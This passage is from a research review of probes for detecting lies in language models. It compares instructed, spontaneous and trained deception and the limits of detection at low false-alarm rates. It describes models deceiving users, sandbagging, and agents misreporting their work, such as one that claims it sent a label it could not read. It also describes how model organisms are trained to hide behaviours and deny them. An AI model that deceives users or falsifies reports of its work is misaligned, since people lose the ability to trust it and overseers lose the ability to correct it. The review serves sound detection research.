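Pandey gave models two kinds of prompt. In one, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model says whether a statement is true or false. For each kind of prompt, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed when the claim was wrong. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads for one kind were also top heads for the other (median 67%).

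Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B made it agree with mistaken users 81% of the time, up from 28%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the heads help the model resist mistaken users but aren't necessary for factual judgment. In Qwen3 8B, however, silencing the shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points, so the effect differs between models. Qwen's accuracy was 50% both before and after, the same as guessing, so it provides little evidence about whether the heads matter for factual judgment.

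Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. The first three scores are far higher than those Ying and colleagues found in chat models when they tested transfer in the other direction.

The two studies don't measure the same thing:

| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| When the probe reads the activations | While the model gives its answer | At the end of the prompt, before the answer |
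| What the sycophancy label means | The model's answer contradicts its earlier one | The user's answer is wrong |
| What the comparison set contains | True and false statements presented as the model's replies | True and false statements for the model to judge |

In both of Pandey's tasks, the model has just read a claim that may be false, so it isn't very surprising that the same heads respond. Ying and colleagues ask whether the model's own answer looks false when it goes along with the user. Both results could be right, because a model could detect that the user's claim is false and still agree without its own answer registering as false.

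The different labels and reading positions are a more convincing explanation than Pandey's, which is that probes trained on all the activations pick up details specific to each task, while a simple difference between averages captures only what the tasks share. According to the more detailed description of the method, the successful probes were also logistic regressions trained on all the activations at one layer. Pandey also cites a low ordinary cosine between the probes, but the weighted cosine shows that this is an unreliable sign of difference.

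The best evidence that models notice an error and agree anyway comes from Qwen3 8B. It agreed with the user on every sycophancy test, yet a probe trained on its activations to distinguish right users from wrong ones transferred to detecting false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. In a model that usually corrects its users, such a signal could come mainly from the cases where it doesn't agree.

Different kinds of answer can also involve the same attention heads without sharing a direction. Pandey found that many of the heads that respond to factual errors also respond when a model agrees or disagrees with an opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but the direction for opinions is almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. The shared heads may contribute to several kinds of false answer, but they are not a universal lie detector.

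Pandey's signal also persists after training that greatly reduces sycophancy. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ only in their later training. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 went from 57 to 51. When Pandey trained Mistral 7B to stop agreeing with mistaken users, its rate of agreement fell from 28% to 2%, but the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.844 to 0.836.

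This result is consistent with the drop that Ying and colleagues found after chat training, because these models had already been through chat training and the probe measured a different signal. It suggests that a model can become much less sycophantic with little change in how it registers a user's mistake. To connect the two findings, a researcher could train one probe on false statements and apply it to both the user's claim and the model's reply in the same conversations. If the probe flagged the claim but not the reply, the model would have registered the user's error without representing its own answer as false in the same way.

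## What a transferring direction detects

A probe that works on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on may have learned to recognise lying. It may also have learned something that usually accompanies lying, and at least six things could play that role. Each can occur without a lie, and a lie can occur without it:

| What a probe may detect | Case without a lie | Lie without it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity of the statement | An honest mistake | A lie that turns out to be true |
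| Intent to mislead | A misleading truth | A bare-faced lie that the liar expects nobody to believe |
| An instruction to deceive | A model that disobeys and tells the truth | A lie nobody asked for |
| A role | A line of dialogue in a story | A lie told as the ordinary assistant |
| Wording | An honest "I do not know" | A lie that claims knowledge |
| Knowing the answer | A correct, honest answer | A lie about something the model is wrong about |

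### Instructions, roles and falsehoods

Natarajan and colleagues believe that instruction-pair probes detect an intent to deceive, but the probes may only recognise the instruction.

Jayabahu applied the same method to the secret-value game, using inserted replies that didn't mention the value, so none of them could be a lie. The probe still distinguished deceptive from honest instructions, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 on conversations and wordings that weren't in its training data. In another test, the model wrote its own answers after a deceptive instruction, and the probe had to separate its lies from the answers where it disobeyed and told the truth. Only two comparisons had enough of both kinds of answer. The AUROC was 0.607 in one and 0.080 in the other, so the probe did not consistently detect lying when the instruction stayed the same.

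There is some evidence that these probes detect more than an unusual instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also trained control probes on instructions about harmless behaviour, such as joking and role play, and the control probes' scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes. However, the default deception probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested roles more directly. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the false answers followed a prompt for the character and the true ones followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

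They also built three tests in which correct answers have a feature more common in lies: the model assigns them a low probability, they contradict a character's private belief, or they break an instruction. In the third test, for example, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

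| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some after orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

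The first four probes come from earlier research, and all of them usually scored "(13)" as more deceptive than "[11]". Chatbots learn both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a probe for one can easily detect the other.

The probe in the last row is the researchers' own. Its perfect score isn't surprising, because they added the orders to answer wrongly to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is more impressive, since the probe's training data contained no characters of this kind. But the probe seems to detect falsehood rather than lying. von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. By this report's definition, neither answer in that test is a lie, so a probe for lying should flag neither.

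Passing the researchers' three tests doesn't prove that a probe is sound. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all of them, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something the researchers hadn't identified must have distorted its scores.

The transfer reported in *Telling FIBS* looks less suspicious. Its probes accurately detected models' false statements about themselves, although their training data contained no such statements. They also detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The probes evidently still work when the subject changes, but this would be true whether they detect falsity or lying.

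A probe may not need activations from the model that is lying. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Google's Gemini carrying out tasks, using activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read those records. One probe detected falsification by Gemini with an AUROC of 0.979. The evidence must have been in the text, because the probe had no access to Gemini's internal state.

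### Directions from role-play

One way to look for a more general signal is to avoid training on lies. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a small Llama model play eight deceptive characters and seven honest ones. The deceptive characters included a spin doctor and a gatekeeper who decides what information gets through, and the honest ones included a whistleblower and an archivist. Each character answered ten questions about what to disclose, such as whether to mention earlier warnings when handing over a project.

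The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character and used the difference between the two groups' averages as a role-play direction. They used no labelled lies, so the direction can't reflect the quirks of any particular set of lies, though it can reflect other differences between the characters, such as their style of speech.

Mahadik and Skapars also applied principal component analysis to the characters' averages. This method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component separated deceptive from honest characters cleanly. When the researchers reduced each reply to its position along the first three components and trained ordinary probes on those three numbers, transfer improved for most pairs of datasets. Performance sometimes fell when the training and test data came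 from the same dataset, as we would expect if the reduction had removed quirks of that dataset that had helped the probes.

The model's default assistant character fell close to the honest group, so the direction may partly measure how far a reply departs from the model's usual manner. Al Zami and colleagues found more evidence that the direction may not be specific to deception. They rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B, along with a sycophancy direction that Mahadik and Skapars had made from five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and five blunt ones, such as a critic. None of these characters was chosen for deceiving anyone, yet the sycophancy direction had an average AUROC of 0.936 across four sets of lies from Liars' Bench and one set of instruction pairs, compared with 0.880 for the deception direction.

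Flattery and deception may share an internal state, since both involve choosing words for their effect on the listener. The directions for both may instead detect a smooth, ingratiating style. The results on these datasets fit either explanation.

### Keeping selected components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) started with an ordinary deception dataset and tried to discard the parts of the activations that don't transfer. They took Llama 3.1 8B's replies in role-playing scenarios where it had a chance to lie, and found the 100 strongest principal components of its activations. A probe can use any subset of these components, and they wanted to know which subset would work on insider trading and sandbagging.

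They first used labelled examples from the new setting to choose components, adding one at a time as long as the AUROC kept improving. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the new setting itself. A rule that transfers was therefore available in the original data, but ordinary training hadn't found it.

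Next, the researchers tried to choose components without seeing the new setting. For each component, they gave another language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples. The model described the difference and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component received a rating above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that received a 6 twice.

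| Test | All activations | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with labelled test data | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, reporting the trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The share of the gap closed is the improvement from descriptions divided by the improvement from labelled data. For insider trading it is 0.175/0.223, or about 78%, which is a substantial gain from descriptions alone. The resulting detector is still poor on sandbagging.

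The chosen components may have little to do with lying. In the judging model's descriptions, several of them contrast denying something with admitting it or giving details, and one might pick up "simple lexical negation", meaning words such as "no" and "not". Hiding an insider trade usually requires denying something, so a component for denial could transfer from role play to insider trading without measuring dishonesty. The gain was smaller in sandbagging, possibly because the model mostly gives wrong answers there instead of denials. When the researchers used labelled data, one component that helped on both tests seemed to contrast talk of illness and leave with talk of projects, which is unlikely to be a general sign of deception.

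### A lie identical to an honest denial

In one Liars' Bench setting, the model receives a hazardous multiple-choice question and has to say only whether it knows the answer. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows, and honest if it doesn't know, so the wording of the reply doesn't reveal whether it is a lie.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's instruction-pair probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, and the role-play direction, read at the same layer, has an AUROC of 0.148. The make-up of the set offers a simpler explanation for these low values than a reversed lie signal. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that treated every denial as deceptive would have an AUROC of 0.916, and one that did the reverse would have an AUROC of 0.084. The observed values are therefore about what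 we would expect from detectors that give denials low scores, whether or not they are lies.

The result also depends on where in the model the probe takes its activations. Halfway through the model, an instruction-pair probe trained the same way scores 0.936 on the same replies. But random directions can reach 0.926 there, probably because denials differ from other replies in so many ways that a random direction often separates them.

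The original deceptive characters control what they disclose, and none pretends to be ignorant. Al Zami and colleagues added four characters who know the answer and deny it, such as a "feigned novice", and six honest characters, only some of whom know it. With these characters, the AUROC rose from 0.148 to 0.882 at the benchmark's layer, and from 0.593 to 0.912 halfway through the model.

To check whether the new direction detected anything besides the wording of a denial, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The activations still differ across these identical replies because a language model computes activations from all the preceding text, including the question.

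| Replies scored | Original role-play direction | Widened direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.593 | 0.912 | 0.319 |
| Exactly "I do not know the answer." | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.006 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared, and neither direction did better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733 on these replies. The problem was even clearer with a direction built only from the ten new characters. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know the answer.

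The widened direction transfers to other lies, with an average AUROC of 0.916 on Llama. At most 2.5% of directions built from randomly chosen characters exceeded 0.828, so the choice of characters matters. The widened direction's advantage over the original role-play direction is less certain, because adding random characters to a random direction improved the average by as much about one time in six.

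### Building a knowledge direction

If wording can't separate the lies from the honest denials, knowledge might. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for it as follows:

1. Write 60 questions that the model can certainly answer, and 60 that nobody can answer because they concern private, unrecorded details of real places.
2. Put each question in the benchmark's format, which asks whether the model knows the answer.
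3. Insert the same denial as the model's reply to every question. Repeat this with a second wording, which gives 240 replies in all.
4. Average the activations over the replies to each group of questions, and subtract the average for unanswerable questions from the average for answerable ones.

The inserted denials are false for the answerable questions and true for the others. The replies are the same in both groups, so wording can't separate them, and a high score should indicate a lie.

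The researchers tested the direction on four models, using replies with matching words. For Gemma, only the opening sentences matched. The last column gives the level that 97.5% of random directions do not exceed.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Widened role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
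| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The evidence is strongest for Mistral, which has the most examples and a result above the random level at all 16 depths tested. Llama's 95% interval, 0.728 to 0.852, just includes the random level. Qwen's result is barely above that level, and Gemma's is below it, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. When the researchers used all of Gemma's denials, the direction reversed, with an AUROC of 0.378.

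Even where the direction works, it may not measure knowledge. The lies and the honest denials are responses to different questions, so some feature of the questions could separate them. A text classifier could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. The honest denials in the benchmark also concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know, unlike the unanswerable training questions, which nobody could answer. On Llama, the ordinary instruction-pair probe from the same layer did about as well as the direction on the same replies, at 0.779.

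A pure measure of knowledge couldn't be a universal cue to lying, because a model that gives a false capital for France and a model that answers honestly both know the right one. Such a measure would help only with denials of knowledge. One check by Al Zami and colleagues fits this. When they removed the part of the direction associated with the words of a denial, its AUROC barely changed on the identical replies but fell from 0.865 to 0.349 on the full set. Most honest replies in the full set are true claims to know the answer, which a measure of knowledge should also score highly.

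Yet the direction scored 0.906 on Llama when the prompt told the model to deceive, so it must detect something besides knowledge. It may detect a mismatch between a statement and what the model believes, since the inserted denials contradicted the model's knowledge in one group but not in the other. Such a mismatch would be close to the best candidate for a universal cue. But the direction scored 0.277 on Gemma in the same test, which is hard to reconcile with a general signal of mismatch.

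Across all the kinds of lie available for each model, the results are just as uneven:

| Average AUROC | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened role-play direction | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.441 | 0.900 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.546 | 0.515 |
| Sum of the two | 0.906 | 0.804 | 0.533 | 0.847 |

Al Zami and colleagues suspected that role-play failed on Qwen because the model rarely stayed in character. A judging model rated only 28% of its replies as fully in character. A different prompt raised this to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than an ordinary probe, so the failure remains unexplained.

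The knowledge direction also relies on the benchmark's phrasing. A version built without that phrasing did as well as the original on the identical replies, but on Mistral its average transfer to other datasets was 0.614, compared with 0.799 for the original. On models trained to hide the user's gender, the original narrowly beat the random directions on Llama but not on Mistral.

### Detection at 1% false alarms

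The better averages still don't make a usable alarm. Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset so that 1% of its honest replies would set off the detector, and measured the average share of lies caught:

| Lies caught at 1% false alarms | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 32% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| Widened role-play direction | 47% | 14% | 2% | 43% |
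| Knowledge direction | 21% | 21% | 2% | 7% |
| Sum of the two directions | 38% | 23% | 3% | 30% |

Adding the knowledge direction to the role-play direction slightly raised Llama's average AUROC but reduced the share of lies caught. These thresholds are also generous, because they rely on labelled honest replies from the setting where the model lies, which somebody monitoring it might not have. The instruction-pair probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on denials of knowledge caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which comes from replies to everyday requests. It ranked most of the lies above the honest replies to hazardous questions, but every lie scored below the threshold.

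In *AgentDecept*, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 18.9% of the deceptive records at a 1% false alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%. If the scores for honest and deceptive records followed bell curves of equal spread, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 71% at a 1% false alarm rate.

### What a test must hold fixed

Transfer is evidence of a universal cue only if the instruction, role, question and wording don't reveal which replies are lies. Researchers can vary these features so that each occurs equally often with lies and honest replies. They can't keep all of them identical for every reply, because a model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so no probe could separate a lie from an honest reply if their conversations matched word for word.

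For instructions, this requires some disobedience. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the instruction matches what the model does, when half the trials have each instruction:

agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d]

Here h is how often the model lies after an honest instruction, and d is how often it lies after a deceptive one. If h is 0 and d is 0.90, the instruction predicts whether the model lies 95% of the time. In about 25 of 500 trials, the model would then not do what the instruction said, and researchers can use only those trials to tell whether a probe detects the instruction or the lying. If the model always obeys, they will have no such trials, however many they run.

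The direction also has to stay the same across settings. Under one prompt in Jayabahu's game, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on the model's answers to rivals, while a probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same answers. A researcher who retrained the probe for every prompt could have mistaken a change in the probe for a reversal in the model.

Knowledge and wording are harder to balance, but a simple experiment could do it. Suppose a document gives the model the code for either a red safe or a blue one, and the user then asks whether it knows the code for one of them:

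| Reply | The document gives that safe's code | The document gives the other safe's code |
|---|---|---|
| "I do not know the code." | Lie | Honest |
| "I know the code." | Honest | Lie |

If all four cells contain the same number of examples and use each colour equally often, neither the reply nor the model's knowledge predicts lying on its own. The researchers could then vary the reason for lying, so that the model wants to protect the safe's owner in one version and to please the user in another. Within each version, they would give the same reason before the honest replies. If a direction learned from one version also detected lies in the other, that would be good evidence of a cue that doesn't depend on motive. The model would have to produce the replies itself, since an inserted sentence isn't the model's lie, and it may be difficult to get enough replies for all four cells.

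## Instructed, spontaneous and trained lies

In most of the experiments discussed so far, people and models lied because a researcher asked them to. A real suspect decides for himself to lie, and a chatbot may mislead its users without being told to. Researchers can also train a model to lie without an instruction. If a cue comes from the order to deceive and not from the lie, it should be missing when nobody gives an order.

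### Assigned lies in people

Psychologists call a lie "sanctioned" when the experimenter asks for it. *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication* (1998) describes an experiment in which 93 students solved anagrams. Someone secretly working for the researchers got two groups of students to cheat by looking at the answers. The experimenter asked one group to hide the cheating from an interviewer and gave the other no instructions about what to say. Compared with the students who lied on request, those who lied without instructions hesitated less, made fewer speech errors, looked at the interviewer less and mentioned other people less.

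Hesitation may therefore be a weaker cue in real liars than in laboratory ones. But these differences are between two groups of liars, so they don't show whether hesitation is weaker, absent or reversed as a cue when people choose to lie. Students without instructions could have confessed instead, so those who lied may have been unusually comfortable lying.

*Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception* defends using assigned lies because neither the speakers nor their interviewers noticed any difference in nervousness or involvement between assigned and unsanctioned lies. However, they noticed no difference between lies and truths either, so their impressions were probably too crude to show whether the two kinds of lies differ.

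There is better evidence that response time is a cue to both kinds of lie. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes a version of the guilty knowledge test in which people who had cheated on their own initiative took longer to deny knowing something than to respond to irrelevant options. The effect size was 0.83, which means the test could pick the cheater out of a pair about 72 times in 100. Like the polygraph version, this test depends on recognition, so it wouldn't help detect a polite lie about a stew.

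### The same model with and without an order to lie

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a role for the model, a fact, and a question about the fact. In one instructed example, the model plays a fleet operator who knows that a delivery vehicle needed remote help, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer honestly, fabricate or omit.

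In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model only a reason to deceive. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure injured a worker. Reporting this will bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. Another language model judged which replies were deceptive.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
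|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The probes transferred well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception (0.980) than the reverse (0.893). Part of this gap arises because spontaneous deception was harder to detect even for a probe trained on it. Compared with probes trained on the same setting they were tested on, the transferred probes kept 98% and 96% of the accuracy, respectively. However, the 0.893 comes from the most successful version of the instructed probe, which was trained on the end of the prompt and then used to score the reply.

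The instructions may explain the asymmetry. In the instructed setting, Luikham labelled replies by the instruction the model had received, so a probe could succeed by detecting that instruction. In the spontaneous setting, both honest and deceptive replies followed a temptation to deceive, so the probe had to rely on some other difference. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and that a probe that learns to detect them can also detect the more obvious ones.

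Transfer was much worse when the probe had to identify the form of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies to the spontaneous prompts, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous examples, however, got at least 92% of each class right in the instructed setting.

The directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Luikham compares these with 0.011, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in a space of 8,192 activations (1/√8192). This comparison is lenient because Ying and colleagues found that most variation in a similar Llama model lies along fewer than 100 directions. With 100 dimensions, random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1, still far below both values. The two kinds of deception therefore seem to share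 part of a direction in this model.

### Detecting deception and changing it

Luikham also steered the model with these directions, and had a judging model score its replies from 0 to 100 for deception. The table shows the scores before and after subtracting each direction:

| Prompt and form of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
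| Incentive only, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Incentive only, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Order to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Order to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

Spontaneous examples produced the better detector, but instructed examples generally produced the better direction for steering. Probes worked best on activations from the reply, while the best steering directions came from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer.

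At the end of the prompt, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. But subtracting the spontaneous direction at that point turned 86% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, and subtracting the instructed direction turned 97%. Subtracting random directions turned 35%, so some replies would have changed anyway. The percentages appear to come from only 29 scenarios, but the differences are large. Evidently, a direction can affect whether a model deceives even if it doesn't help much in predicting whether the model will.

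### Spontaneous deception that detectors miss

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found much worse detection of spontaneous deception. They use lie detectors to decide which of a model's replies an expensive reviewer should check during training. Their detector for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.98, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test were spontaneous. Even if it had guessed at random on those and ranked every other reply perfectly, its AUROC would have been

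0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98

The researchers then tested instructed and spontaneous deception separately, comparing each deceptive reply with a truthful reply to the same question. Across two models and two sets of training data, the detector scored the deceptive reply higher in 90% to 100% of instructed pairs and 53% to 72% of spontaneous pairs. At its usual threshold, it flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous deceptive replies and 2% of the larger model's.

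But some of these replies are barely deceptive. In one, a logistics system admits to a religious leader that explosives passed through its checkpoint undetected, in almost the same words as the truthful reply. The detector gave both replies a score of 0.09. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Luikham's scenarios were simpler, with one fact and a direct question about it, which may be why the probes there did better.

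An order to deceive can also change how a model deceives. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that in one condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time when lying was merely useful and 88% when the prompt told it to. With the instruction, models more often invented policies, left things out or used coercion. But the instructed prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the order alone may not explain these differences.

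### Agents that misreport their work

In *AgentDecept*, models carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, without being asked to lie. Each of the 477 tasks adds one of six kinds of pressure, including orders from an apparent authority, threats to the model's future use and broken files. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but found the attachment unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label.

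A judging model compares what the agent reports with the record of what it saw and did, and looks for three forms of deception:

- falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts
- concealment, leaving out an important fact the agent already knew when its report should have included it
- equivocation, evasive wording about a problem the agent had already seen

It found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's runs and in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A run counted as deceptive if the agent's report was misleading, whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

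The falsification probe mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.979, caught only seven of 37 cases (18.9%) at a 1% false-alarm rate. With so few cases, its true detection rate is quite uncertain. The 1% rate is also per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, about 15% of honest runs of that length would trigger at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

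A detector for all three forms of deception (falsification, concealment and equivocation) had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 17.9% of cases. Its test contained only two more deceptive runs than the test of falsification, so it provides almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation. The probe results also aren't separated by type of pressure, so they can't show whether the signal depends on the agent's reason for deceiving.

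### Does a trained liar believe what it denies?

Researchers often study trained lies with model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe what it says, or have merely learned to give that answer.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is more like an opossum playing dead than a poker player bluffing. The opossum fools predators by instinct, whereas the poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. To tell which one a model resembles, researchers would have to change what the listener knows or suspects and see whether the model adapts, as a poker player would.

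Smith and colleagues also question whether lies told on instruction are really lies. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who falsely assures the president that some documents are safe. Its reply describes the agent's posture and steady voice, as a story would. In another, Gemma 3 27B has to answer a question whose correct answer would supposedly help the user build a bioweapon. It often picks a wrong answer and then explains that it did so on purpose, which makes it hard to call the answer an attempt to deceive.

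A prompt might also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it usually kept saying it was Qwen under questioning. They think it may have believed this, in which case it was not lying.

A detector trained on role play may still work on other deception, but Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't establish whether it does without examples they can confidently label.

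Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of belief in seven earlier families of model organisms that anyone can download. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. Many of these organisms were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Even without being trained as a model organism, it falsely said that it had a hidden objective, and it claimed to have four other hidden behaviours in 18% to 20% of its answers to questions about them. Two Qwen models claimed to have those four behaviours in at most 2.5% of answers. So when a probe fails to flag a trained Llama model's denial, the model may not have been lying.

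### Thirteen models with a hidden belief

To get clearer examples, Cooney and colleagues trained versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to write out their reasoning before answering. There were seven hidden behaviours, such as making deliberate mistakes in English maths questions, inventing citations about AI safety and tailoring answers to a user the model believes is female. This produced 13 models, because one version did not lie consistently enough. They trained each as follows:

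1. Write a system prompt that describes the behaviour and tells the model to acknowledge it in its reasoning but deny it to the user.
2. Generate about 2,000 questions, some of which should bring out the behaviour, and add ordinary trivia questions.
3. Collect the original model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, discarding examples whose reasoning doesn't clearly show the belief.
4. Have another model make small edits for consistency.
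5. Remove the system prompt and train the model on the edited examples.

One of the resulting models translated "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form of the verb because it reasoned that the user was female. When the user asked directly, it reasoned that it knew her gender but then denied knowing it.

A model could learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief. The researchers therefore tested the gender and maths models on new kinds of questions that involved the belief without asking about it. The gender models used the intended gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an earlier model from Liars' Bench. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. The other seven models had no comparable test, so the evidence for their beliefs comes mainly from their written reasoning.

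### Prompted lies compared with trained ones

Cooney and colleagues used Varied Deception, the trivia test described earlier, for prompted lies. It has 64 prompts that lead a model to lie and 64 that encourage honesty. The researchers keep only questions that the model answers correctly after a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The researchers do not break down the results by motive, and they acknowledge that some of the role-play prompts may change the model's beliefs.

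They tested four detectors: the instruction-pair probe, the detector that asks unrelated questions, a judging model that reads the reasoning and answer, and a new "Did you lie?" probe. The new probe reads a model's activations as it answers that question about its previous message. Its training data include liars who confess and liars who deny it, so the probe can't learn that "no" means honest.

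Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. For the judge, part of this trend comes from whether the model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out theirs. The trend for the "Did you lie?" probe also has clear exceptions. For example, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested, and 0.74 on the much less capable Llama.

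On the trained models, the three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

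Cooney and colleagues conclude that the "Did you lie?" probe retains the most signal. Its balanced accuracy supports this, but its AUROC is no higher than that of the instruction-pair probe. If scores followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a threshold with 1% false alarms. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is therefore largely due to its strict threshold. This probe still ranks trained lies much less well than prompted ones.

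The drop could be due to the training or to the subject of the lies, which also differs in these models. To separate the two, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the system prompt about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie even when a prompt causes it. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, so its drop seems to be due to the training. This comparison covers only one of the hidden behaviours.

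### The circularity of proving a lie

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but it had the advantage of being able to read their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning stated the hidden belief.

To prove that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. A collection of proven lies therefore leaves out any lie that no existing method can detect. Detectors that read a model's activations may also look better than they are on such a collection, if a belief is easier to find there when the model states it in its reasoning. Wrong labels would instead make a good detector look bad.

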